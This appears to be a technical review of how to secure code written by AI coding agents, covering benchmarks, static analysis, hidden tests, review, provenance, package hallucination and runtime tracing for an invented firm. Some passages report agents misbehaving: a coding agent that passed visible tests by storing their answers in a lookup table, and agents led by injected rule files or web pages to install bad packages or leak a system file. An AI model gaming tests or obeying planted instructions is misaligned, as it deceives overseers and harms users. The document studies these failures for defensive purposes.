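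|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

The firm should add the extra sentence to every request because doing so takes almost no effort, but more than half of the tasks still ended in broken or insecure code.

Success rates varied widely with the type of flaw. Across all six agents, without the reminder, 34.3% of attempts succeeded when the danger was a memory error, 23.9% when it was an injection flaw, 18.3% when it was a fault in access control, and only 0.7% when the code might reveal information it should withhold. Wu and colleagues suggest that a good agent checks memory bounds as part of writing careful code, whereas the instructions never state who may see which data. Testing for this unstated rule is still reasonable,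 because an attacker can exploit its absence and people who request code this way often leave such rules out.

These results don't estimate the share of ordinary changes that contain a flaw, because every task is based on code where somebody had already made a security mistake, and most tasks were chosen in a way that favoured large projects and complicated repairs.

Other benchmarks built from real projects give similar results. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that on *SecureVibeBench*, which has 105 C and C++ tasks from 41 open-source projects, the best combination of agent and model produced correct and secure code 23.8% of the time. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, reports that most working solutions in the *SusVibes* benchmark were insecure even when the request hinted at the vulnerability. In contrast, *Secure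 and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that when Claude Code was tested with the model Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks, 94.2% of its solutions worked and 86.7% both worked and were secure. Adding a general instruction to write secure code raised the share that both worked and were secure only to 87.9%, and lowered the share that worked to 88.8%. Recent agents score anywhere from about 16% to 87%, so the choice of tasks probably matters more than the choice of model.

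Published code is closer to the firm's situation. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 public files on the code-hosting site GitHub that were attributed to AI tools. They found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of files, with the highest rates in Python. This is near the firm's assumed 10%, although files and changes are different units and a detector misses some flaws.

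### Compilers and static analysis

The first check a change meets is the compiler or type checker. It rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, such as a misspelt variable name or a number where the program needs text. In the hypothetical case, the order-lookup function might look like this:

```python
def look_up_order(order_number):
    number = order_number.strip()
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = '" + number + "'"
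    return database.execute(query)
```

A type checker reports no error, because every piece of text is where text is allowed. It therefore never detects this flaw unless the database library requires commands to have a special type that ordinary text doesn't have.

Static analysis, which examines code for faults without running it, can do better by following untrusted input through the program. It treats `order_number` as tainted because the value comes from outside. The `strip` function only removes spaces, so `number` is tainted too, and joining it to the command taints `query`. On the last line the tainted command reaches the database, and the analyser reports SQL injection. The safe version replaces the last two lines with one:

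```python
    return database.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = ?", (number,))
```

The database now receives the command and the value separately, so the value can't change the command and the analyser has nothing to report.

This works only if the analyser's rules list every untrusted input. Rules written for websites might cover web forms but not a value that another agent supplies through a tool call, so the firm should add the arguments of every agent tool to the list. The safe version still has a fault, because it returns a customer's order to anyone who supplies the order number. The analyser can't flag this unless someone at the firm thinks to write a rule that every query on the orders table must also check the customer's identity.

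In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) tested two popular analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, on 1,080 code samples written by GPT-4o. Each coding task given to the model targeted one known weakness. Trained reviewers checked the samples by hand and found the target weakness in 39% of them. The table applies the results to the invented firm, with false positive rates calculated from the published precision.

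| Tool | Detection rate | False positive rate | Flawed changes flagged (of 200) | Clean changes flagged (of 1,800) | Precision for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 11% | 68 | 193 | 26% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 32% | 108 | 574 | 16% |
| Both tools agree | 30% | 6% | 60 | 109 | 36% |

CodeQL alone would miss 132 of the 200 flawed changes, and about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may make different mistakes, so the firm should measure its own rates. CodeQL also had a low detection rate in an earlier test on code from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, cited in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026). It found the target weakness in 18.46% of samples, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%.

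A second analyser may not help much. *SecDrift* (2026) ran Semgrep alongside Bandit, an analyser for Python, and Semgrep found nothing that Bandit had missed among the 515 flagged samples.

A language model can help sort a static analyser's warnings. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), an industrial study that wasn't specific to AI-written code, the best method was 93–94% accurate. Its recall stayed below the 90% that firms expect, so people still had to check some warnings. A filter also can't recover a flaw the analyser never reported.

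### Tests the agent can see

Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They can detect any fault that changes a result, but only if somebody thought to test for it. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the agent Kimi-K3 wrote a service that imports uploaded files. The agent compiled the code and wrote 33 checks of its own. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because an uploaded file could determine what kinds of object the program created.

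If the agent can see the tests, it can also write code that passes them and does little else. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied this with 30 tasks in C, Python and Go, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents received a description of the program and a set of visible tests, each of which covered one feature. The researchers kept a second set hidden. These held-out tests combined the same features in ways that the description already required, so a complete program should pass both sets. The researchers measured

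gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

The most extreme result came from OpenAI's agent Codex, which was asked to write a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up the answers in that table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

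Deliberate tricks like this were rare. A more typical database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because it handled joining, grouping and filtering separately and couldn't combine them in one query. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out results "reward hacking", which seems too strong for an unfinished design. Still, either program would mislead a firm that looked only at the visible tests. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

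Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler. The firm should therefore keep some tests hidden even if its visible tests are thorough. If it sends an agent the full text of every hidden test that fails, those tests will soon no longer be hidden. It could instead tell the agent which requirement its code failed to meet, and write new hidden tests from time to time.

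An agent that can edit the tests can pass them even more easily. The firm should store the tests where the agent can't write, and run them in a separate environment. Wu and colleagues copied only the files that the agent was allowed to edit into a fresh environment and ran the hidden tests there. Some changes require new tests, and a person should approve those tests separately.

Tests can also reject correct code. If a test expects the message "Order not found", a function that returns "No such order" will fail even if the specification allows either message. A firm can look for tests that accept bad code or reject good code by running each test on code known to be good and code known to be bad. Wu and colleagues accepted a security test only if it failed on the vulnerable code and passed on the repaired code. They had rewritten the existing tests because many checked the program's text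 instead of its behaviour, so a solution could sometimes pass by including the right comment.

### Mutation testing and fuzzing

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A program inserts small faults into the code, one at a time, and runs the tests on each faulty version, called a mutant. If the tests still pass, they can't detect that fault.

Suppose a function approves a refund if the customer placed the order and the amount is at most €100. Its two tests check that it approves a refund for a customer's own €50 order and refuses one for the customer's own €150 order. The firm then adds tests for the customer's own order of exactly €100 and a stranger's €50 order.

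| Deliberate fault | Two original tests | All four tests |
|---|---|---|
| "At most €100" becomes "less than €100" | missed | detected |
| "At most €100" becomes "at least €100" | detected | detected |
| The check that the customer placed the order disappears | missed | detected |

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect, excluding those that behave the same as the original. Here it rises from one in three to three in three. The third row is the most useful for security because it shows that the original tests didn't include a stranger's order. But mutation testing can only alter existing code. If the agent had never written the ownership check, there would be no check to delete, and the tests could get a perfect score even though strangers could collect refunds.

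A fuzzer feeds a program many unusual inputs and looks for crashes, hangs and error messages. If it sent a single apostrophe to the flawed order-lookup function, the apostrophe would end the quoted text too early and the database would report a syntax error. An engineer who investigated the error would find the injection flaw.

Ordinary tests written by a language model aren't a good substitute for fuzzing. *SAFuzz* (2026), which presents a fuzzer for AI-written code, examined tests generated by an existing tool. On average 21% were invalid, and the tests failed to detect timeouts and memory overflows. A fuzzer's reports are easier to confirm because each one includes the input that caused the failure, although some failures don't matter. Fuzzing is weakest at finding faults that don't cause a crash or hang, such as a function returning another customer's order.

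### Review by a second model

A second model can read the whole change and look for problems that no rule or test describes. Using a different model from the one that wrote the code makes sense, because models differ in which flaws they avoid. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, at least one of the six agents produced working, secure code on 44.0% of tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best agent alone. That difference is the most that could be gained by always picking the right answer from the six, and it doesn't measure how well the agents review code.

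Writing secure code and finding flaws also seem to be separate skills. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that a model's scores on benchmarks for finding, exploiting or repairing vulnerabilities do not indicate how secure its own code will be. A model that often writes insecure code could therefore still be a useful reviewer, but the firm would have to test it as one.

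*GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested Copilot's review feature on code with known vulnerabilities. The feature often missed serious flaws, including SQL injection, and mostly commented on minor issues like style and spelling. Newer models may do better.

False alarms are also a problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models and found that they frequently rejected correct code as failing its requirements. More elaborate instructions could make this worse. Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily fix it. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. More than 80 agents, including some instructed to argue against the finding, agreed that the flaw existed, but a single practical test showed that it didn't.

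When a reviewing model reports a flaw, the firm should ask it for an input that triggers the flaw, and run the code on that input before anyone spends time on the report. This would remove many false alarms, but some real flaws are hard to demonstrate. The model also needs the firm's access rules in writing. Without them, it cannot determine whose orders a customer may see any better than a static analyser can.

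### Human review

People sometimes notice a missing rule without being told. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 developers working with AI assistants. One immediately saw that a profile-update function took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could impersonate another user. A second asked the assistant about further security problems and learned of one. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

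Studies differ on how much AI-written code people review. Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which colleagues can discuss before merging it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged open-source pull requests written by a person with AI had no outside review or comment. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), however, the typical project merged almost nothing without review. Both findings could be right, because the second study gives each project equal weight, while a few very active projects could dominate the first. Among projects that skipped reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Leaving test changes unreviewed may save time, but a weakened test can let many later faults through.

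*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. The review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that used AI than for others, though weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull request, which suggests reviewers were paying less attention to human-written code as well.

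The most detailed evidence comes from one software company, whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests and a panel of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, which is 2.09 times the baseline. AI probably doesn't account for the whole rise, and the paper's main estimate of its effect is a factor of 1.46.

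Human review didn't keep up with the company's total number of pull requests, which grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, as did the share that reversed an earlier change. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which would probably have raised the share of reversals, but weak evidence about security. The merge rate can stay level while code gets worse if reviewers become more lenient. A reversal happens only after someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change. The flawed order-lookup function works for ordinary order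 numbers, so the firm would merge it and have no reason to reverse it until somebody exploited it. The number of reversals also grew. He and colleagues estimate that reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8.

The invented firm can't expect people to review every change carefully. At 20 minutes each, its 2,000 weekly changes would take 667 hours, or full-time work for about 17 people. It would do better to reserve careful human review for changes to permissions, payments, database access and the tests.

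### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every possible input, including those that tests miss. Someone writes a property of the code in formal logic, and a program called a solver tries to prove that the property always holds or to find an input that breaks it. The solver may not settle the question in a reasonable time.

Suppose a C function reserves memory for n items of four bytes each. It stores the total size as an unsigned 32-bit number, which starts again from zero at 2³². The required property is

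4n < 2³² for every n that the function accepts.

If the function doesn't limit n, a solver can find the counterexample n = 1,073,741,825. The true size is 4,294,967,300 bytes, but the program stores it as 4, so it reserves four bytes and then writes far beyond them.

*Broken by Default* (2026) used the Z3 solver to find 90 flaws in AI-written C and Python code. The ordinary static analysers in the study caught only two, and CodeQL caught none. The comparison favours the solver because it counts only flaws the solver found. Even so, it suggests that analysers that look for known patterns are poor at detecting arithmetic errors.

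Proving that a whole program is secure is much harder than finding one flaw. The solver works on a mathematical model of the code, which may leave out the database or the operating system. It also checks only the properties it is given. It could prove that every order returned belongs to the customer who asked for it, but only if someone had written that rule down first. The firm could reasonably write and prove such rules for the small amount of code that decides who may see what. For most of its 2,000 weekly changes, proof would probably cost more than it was worth.

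### When agents revise their own code

An agent often revises its code several times before anyone merges it, and a revision can introduce new flaws. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten samples of C and Java code that they had checked for vulnerabilities. They had GPT-4o "improve" each sample ten times under each of four kinds of instruction, without human intervention, and examined the 400 results with static analysis and manual review.

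The paper's abstract reports a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities, the most severe of four levels, after five rounds. The baseline for this figure is unclear, because the original samples had no known vulnerabilities and the paper doesn't show the calculation. The other results do support a rise. Samples averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities of any severity in the first round and 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities, compared with 38 for requests to improve security.

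*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) later ran 96 sequences of revisions with GPT-4o and found a similar problem. After ten rounds, 43.7% of the sequences had more vulnerabilities than they started with, and explicit instructions to strengthen security only reduced this to 28.6%. The other models tested showed the same tendency.

Rejecting revisions that add static analysis warnings may not prevent hidden degradation, in which a revision removes or weakens a protection without causing a warning. Deleting an ownership check, for example, leaves no suspicious pattern for the analyser to find. When Chen and colleagues ran static analysis after each round and rejected any revision that added a warning, the rate of hidden degradation rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. If these are shares of the 96 sequences, they represent 12 and 20 cases, a difference that could be due to chance.

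Revision can also improve security. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), three rounds of self-correction raised the average share of secure code across five models from 70.74% to 79.43%, though later rounds occasionally undid earlier repairs. Shukla and colleagues probably got different results because they started with secure code, which had more room to get worse, while much of the code in the Reflexion study was insecure to begin with and the revisions were meant to correct it.

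The firm should therefore repeat all its checks on the final version, even if an earlier one passed. It should also compare that version with the last one a person approved, and list any input checks, permission checks or error handling that have disappeared. Chen and colleagues' system records the protective parts of the code and rejects revisions that remove them. They report that this reduced hidden degradation to 2.1%. They chose this approach over formal proof because many security properties are hard to express in logic. The system protects only checks that somebody has already written, so the order-lookup function would still need a test or a reviewer to ensure that customers see only their own orders.

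## Checking the origin and dependencies of agent-written code

Tests and reviews apply only to the version of the code that somebody examined. If an agent edits its code after a reviewer approves it, or the build downloads a different version of a library, the firm may run code that nobody has checked. The firm therefore needs evidence that it is running the code it reviewed, and it needs to know where the libraries came from.

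### From commit to deployment

In the hypothetical case, the coding agent finishes the order-lookup function and saves the change as a commit in Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Git identifies each commit by a hash that covers the files, the previous commit and the author's name. The harness then signs the commit. It should use a key that belongs only to that agent, because signing with an employee's key would make the agent's work look like the employee's.

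When a reviewer approves a change, the platform that hosts the code can sign a record of who wrote it and who approved it. SLSA, a framework of graded requirements for software, covers these records in its Source Track. In an earlier SLSA draft, the track's main purpose is to verify that a revision followed the expected process. In version 1.2 of the specification, level 2 of the track covers history and provenance, and level 3 covers continuous enforcement of technical controls. One useful control would cancel an approval if anyone changes the code afterwards.

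Next, a build service fetches the approved commit, builds it into a runnable package, and signs an attestation, usually in the in-toto format. In an in-toto statement, the "subject" identifies the package by its hash, and the "predicate" contains the claims about it. For a build, these claims include the source repository, the commit and the build platform. The guide *Verified Builds* describes signing with Sigstore, which ties the signature to the identity of the automated build job instead of a long-lived secret key. Sigstore also records the job's short-lived certificate in a public log.

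Before the package goes live, deployment software checks the signature, hashes the package again and compares the commit with the approved one. The table shows three possible outcomes, using invented hashes.

| | Normal change | Edit after review | Package replaced after build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit the reviewer approved | 5c2e | 5c2e | 5c2e |
| Commit in the build attestation | 5c2e | d07b | 5c2e |
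| Package hash in the build attestation | 91af | 3b68 | 91af |
| Package hash at deployment | 91af | 3b68 | 44e0 |
| May it run? | yes | no | no |

A customer who receives the package may not want to examine all these records. A trusted verifier can examine them once and sign a verification summary. SignPath's *SLSA Attestations* explains that this summary confirms the SLSA level without the technical details.

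The order-lookup function would pass every check in the table despite its SQL injection flaw, because an agent with a valid key can sign flawed code. The build process can also release malicious code. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites an attack on Ultralytics, a Python project with 8.9 million downloads a month, in which the project's own automated workflow released versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. An attestation naming that workflow would have been accurate even though the releases were malicious. The firm should therefore require human review of changes to the build instructions and deny the agent access to the build service.

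### Recording which agent wrote what

The build attestation identifies a commit, but not the model, instructions or other inputs used to write the code. SLSA recommends but doesn't require its own attestation formats, and in-toto accepts other predicate types, so the firm can define one for authorship. It could list the commit hash, the agent's identity, the model, the harness version, the task, and hashes of the instruction files and the trace.

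This would be weaker evidence than a build attestation. Someone who doubts a build can often repeat it and compare the results, whereas a model may write different code from the same input each time. The firm also depends on the supplier to identify the model correctly. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) tested a model through the name "deepseek-chat", which nominally meant DeepSeek V3.2, but response data from the same period identified it as "deepseek-v4-flash". The authorship record should therefore include the name the firm requested and the identifier the supplier returned.

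Labelling individual lines is harder. Git can show which commit last changed each line, which identifies the author if each agent commits under its own name. But a person who reformats a file becomes the apparent author of every line that changes, and code that an employee pastes from a chat window appears under the employee's name. Recording edits in the harness as the agent makes them is more precise, but may miss changes the agent makes by running a script.

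There is little published evidence on how accurate line-level authorship labels are, and much research labels only whole pull requests. Some pull requests labelled as human work may contain code from an AI assistant, which would make human and AI pull requests look more alike than they are. The firm can use authorship labels to find a faulty model's earlier code, but it shouldn't use them to decide which code to test.

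### Packages that don't exist

Most programs use packages, which are ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can then register that name and upload malware for the next person or agent who follows the model's suggestion. This is called slopsquatting.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often models name packages that don't exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, collected the package names from install commands, and asked the models which packages the code needed. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% were missing from the package registries. The average share of missing names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

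The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. For 43% of the prompts, the model repeated the name in all ten runs, and for 39% it never did. Recurring names are the most useful to an attacker, who can predict what a model will suggest. They are also the easiest to find in advance, so a firm can run typical requests and block the invented names that come up.

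Churilov ran the study's prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented 3.6–5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and the one open-weight model was no worse than some of the commercial ones. The five models had 104 invented names in common. The comparison with 2024 is approximate because Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements instead of asking the models to list packages.

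These rates also depend on how carefully researchers count. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper sometimes counted correct code as a mistake, because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the code. For example, developers install "scikit-learn" but import "sklearn". Correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

Of the 2,282 distinct names the five models invented, people registered 25 within about six months. Most of these packages may be harmless, but at least one was an attack. The models generated its name in late April 2026, when nobody had registered it on npm. Someone later published malware under that name. The registry's own removal process caught the package, and npm had replaced it with a placeholder by the time Churilov checked in November. Checking whether the package existed would have stopped an agent in April but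 let the malware through while it was online, whereas a list of approved packages would have blocked it throughout.

Agents that can look things up invent fewer package names, though the evidence is uneven. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that giving models retrieved information lowered the average share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models, some of them very small. The security company TrendAI reports that coding agents with web search and step-by-step reasoning roughly halved the number of invented names, but it tested them only on the ten tasks where models without these tools had done worst. Part of the improvement may be due to chance, because the same models would probably do somewhat better on those tasks on a second try.

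*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) measured how often the coding agent Cursor makes a related mistake, downloading from the wrong code repository. Cursor chose a wrong repository name in 6.6% of runs with a web search and 99.1% of runs without one. The model and the wording of the request affected whether Cursor searched, so they may explain part of the difference. The harness should look up the repository name every time instead of letting the agent decide whether to search.

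### Lockfiles, allowlists and waiting periods

A lockfile lists the exact version of every package a program uses, including packages that other packages need, and usually a hash of each. If the build service installs only what matches the lockfile, the live program will have the same packages as the version the firm tested. But a lockfile can include a badly chosen package, so the firm has to check each new entry.

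An allowlist names the packages and sources that agents may use without asking, and a person approves anything else. This is practical only if new packages are fairly rare. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests by agents added a dependency, a package that the program needs. At that rate, a person would have to approve 26 of the invented firm's 2,000 weekly changes.

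*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) suggests a much heavier workload. It covers 33,596 agent pull requests from the same public collection, AIDev, and its figures imply about 24,000 added dependencies. A few pull requests that each added dozens of packages could explain part of the gap, and the studies probably also count additions differently. The firm should measure its own rate before deciding how many people it needs.

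Agents can't be relied on to do this checking themselves. Bagmar and Saraf asked nine combinations of harness and model to set up software projects whose files contained a bad dependency. The agents almost always noticed an obvious misspelling. But when the files pointed to an untrusted web address, six combinations installed the package in all ten runs, and the other three refused every time. All nine installed versions with published vulnerabilities in all of 270 runs.

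Whether an agent refused an untrusted package depended as much on the harness as on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 refused a package from an untrusted local source in all 10 runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 with Copilot CLI. When the package came from the untrusted web address, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused it in no runs with Claude Code and in all 10 with Copilot CLI. A firm that changes its harness should therefore repeat its security tests, even if it keeps its model.

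Some agents warned about a package only after installing it. In Claude Code, Opus named the published vulnerability in 28 of 30 runs, but always after the installation. Such a warning still gives a developer time to replace a vulnerable library before releasing the program, but it does not protect against a malicious package that runs its code during installation.

Bagmar and Saraf therefore built a check that runs before the install command. It compares the package name with known names, confirms that the package exists, and examines its age, source and recorded vulnerabilities. The check caught 10 of the 11 kinds of bad dependency it was built to catch. Its name and source tests also flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages. The check would probably catch a smaller share of unfamiliar cases, and it examines only one kind of install command. Bagmar and Saraf recommend that a finished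 version examine all the packages about to be installed.

The firm can also refuse releases that are less than a few days old. According to Bagmar and Saraf, malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, received more than 119,000 downloads in under three hours in 2026. A one-day waiting period would have kept the firm's agents from installing them during those hours. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the firm needs a quick way for a person to approve exceptions.

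Waiting before installing new packages does little to protect against invented package names, because an attacker can register one and leave it there until the waiting period has passed. When Churilov checked the registries in November, the newest of the 25 registered packages was more than five weeks old.

### Scanning for known vulnerabilities

A dependency scanner compares the versions in a lockfile with a database of published vulnerabilities. Singla and colleagues did this for dependencies that agents and people had added or updated, using only warnings published before each pull request. Agents chose a vulnerable version in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version already existed for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices, so a scanner could have suggested a replacement.

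The human pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes each and the agents' fewer than two, so the two groups were evidently doing different work, and the comparison doesn't establish that agents are more careless. The firm has good reason to scan both kinds of pull request.

A scanner can find only the vulnerabilities in its database. Most public vulnerabilities receive a CVE number, an identifier in a shared international list. NIST used to try to add details, such as a severity score and the products affected, to every entry in its National Vulnerability Database. In April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would prioritise entries that meet certain criteria, because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. According to The Hacker News (2026), one criterion is that the vulnerability appears in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

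Other vulnerabilities will still appear in the database, marked as lowest priority and not scheduled for immediate work. NIST also moved its backlog of entries published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It did not estimate what share of new entries would go without added details, so its announcement does not support the claim that it stopped work on most of them. Users can ask NIST to add details to a particular entry.

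Because of the change, a serious vulnerability may have no severity score, and it will pass unnoticed if the firm blocks only packages scored "high". The scanner should treat a missing score as unknown and send the package to a person. It should also use other sources, such as OSV, the open vulnerability database that Bagmar and Saraf's check consults. None of these sources would help with a vulnerability that nobody has reported.

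### Files that instruct an agent

An agent's code also depends on rule files, which contain standing instructions for a project; skills, which bundle instructions and sometimes scripts for particular tasks; and tool definitions, which describe the functions an agent can call. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes how an altered rule file can change which package an agent imports. The firm should keep all these files under version control, require a person to approve changes, and have the harness load only files whose hashes match the approved versions. If a rule later proves harmful, the firm can use the hashes in the authorship records to find the code an agent wrote under it.

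Ordinary static analysis is little help in checking plain-language instructions, but the firm can test their effects. It could keep a fixed set of 50 coding tasks and run the agent on them several times before and after each change to an instruction file. A new package or a rise in security warnings would be a reason to examine the change more closely. This test could still miss an instruction that applies only in rare situations, much as a behavioural audit can miss a backdoor whose trigger never comes up.

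Tool definitions from another company's server need checking more often, because the server can send a new description without anyone changing the firm's own files. The harness should hash the definition each time it connects and ask for approval if the hash has changed.

The firm should also choose skills itself. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) gave 15,000 prompts to four models and eight agents and found that the models invented skill names 36.0% of the time on average and the agents 36.9%. Registries rarely verify who publishes a skill, so an attacker could register these invented names as well. Defences against invented names made the agents much less useful, and even the best-defended system recommended the correct skill only about one time in six. Keeping approved copies of skills on an internal server avoids the problem, as long as agents can't install others.

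Agents also follow instructions in files that nobody at the firm has approved, such as the setup guide in a newly downloaded project. The bad dependencies in Bagmar and Saraf's tests came from ordinary project files like these. Since the firm can't review every such file in advance, it has to check what the agent does after reading one.

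## Recording what an agent does while it runs

To check an agent's actions, the firm first needs a record of them. It can record them in three main places: a gateway between the harness and the tools, the harness itself, and the operating system's kernel. The kernel is the core program that other programs rely on to open files, start processes and use the network.

### One file read, recorded three times

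Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the firm's refund policy. The harness sends the request to the model, along with a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call to run `read_file` on `/data/refunds.txt`. The harness passes the call through the gateway to a tool server, a program on the same machine that runs tools. The tool server opens the file through the kernel and returns the text. The harness adds the text to the conversation, and the model writes the summary.

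Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, compare the information available at each point. The table adapts their example, with invented numbers.

| Recording point | Record of the file read | Missing from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Tool `read_file`, argument `/data/refunds.txt`, message headers | Anything that doesn't pass through the gateway |
| Harness | Tool `read_file`, argument `/data/refunds.txt`, session 55, turn 2 | What the tool server did to answer the call |
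| Kernel | Process 812, started by process 790, opened `/data/refunds.txt` | The tool, the session and the file's contents |

Differences between the records can reveal a fault. If a faulty tool server opened a second file, the kernel record would show it, but the gateway and harness records would not. In the order-lookup case, the harness record would be the most useful, provided it included results, because it would show that a question about one customer had returned every customer's orders. The kernel record would show only that a program had exchanged data with the database, which happens all day.

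### Joining the records into one trace

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names and formats for records of what software does. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation. A span has its own identifier, the identifier of the whole trace, and the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. The refund task could produce four spans with the same trace identifier.

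| Span | Parent | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| a1: agent run | none | Agent name, conversation 55 |
| b2: model call | a1 | Reply contains tool call `call_7f` |
| c3: tool execution | a1 | `read_file`, `call_7f` |
| d4: model call | a1 | Reply contains the summary |

An identifier such as `call_7f` links a model's request to the operation that carried it out. An example message from OpenTelemetry includes one, and documentation from Axiom, which sells log storage, lists separate fields for the agent and the conversation. With these fields, an investigator can start from one file read and find the rest of the conversation, or start from an agent and find everything it did in a given week.

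The harness has to send an identifier with the request so that the gateway's record can join the same trace. Toyoda and colleagues put the identifier in the HTTP headers or in the metadata of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for communication between harnesses and tool servers, and the gateway copies it into its own record. An identifier that doesn't match any request the harness sent is a sign that something is wrong with the records.

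The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry labels the one for model calls "Development", and the database company Greptime (2026) lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 renamed the field for the model's supplier, so a search using the old name will miss newer records. The firm should store the conventions' version number with each trace.

Kernel records are harder to join because they contain no tool-call identifier. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, present a program that infers the connection. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. One of these programs copies the text that the agent exchanges with its model, at the point where the encryption software handles it unencrypted. Another records new processes, opened files and network connections. AgentSight then looks for three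 kinds of evidence that a model's reply led to an event:

- the process that caused the event descends from the agent's own process;
- the event happened shortly after the reply, within a window of 100–500 milliseconds;
- a filename, web address or command in the reply also appears in the event.

These signals don't prove the cause, although Zheng and colleagues write that they "definitively establish" it. An event can follow a reply by chance, particularly when several agents share a machine, and some tools take longer than half a second to act. Combining the signals still makes a large log much easier to read. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second language model that read the result identified an attack. This was a single demonstration with no harmless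 runs, so it doesn't provide a false positive rate.

The recording itself took little computation. Zheng and colleagues timed three programming tasks, three times each, with and without AgentSight. The tasks took 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9% longer with AgentSight running, or 2.9% on average.

### How many actions each point covers

If an agent's action goes unrecorded, investigators have no record of it to join with others. To find such actions, Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope, a program that measures which of an agent's actions a runtime control checks. They count an action as checked if it passes through a point where the control evaluates it. The control may still make the wrong decision about that action, which the next section covers.

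The researchers listed 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, then worked out which ones a control in each position could check.

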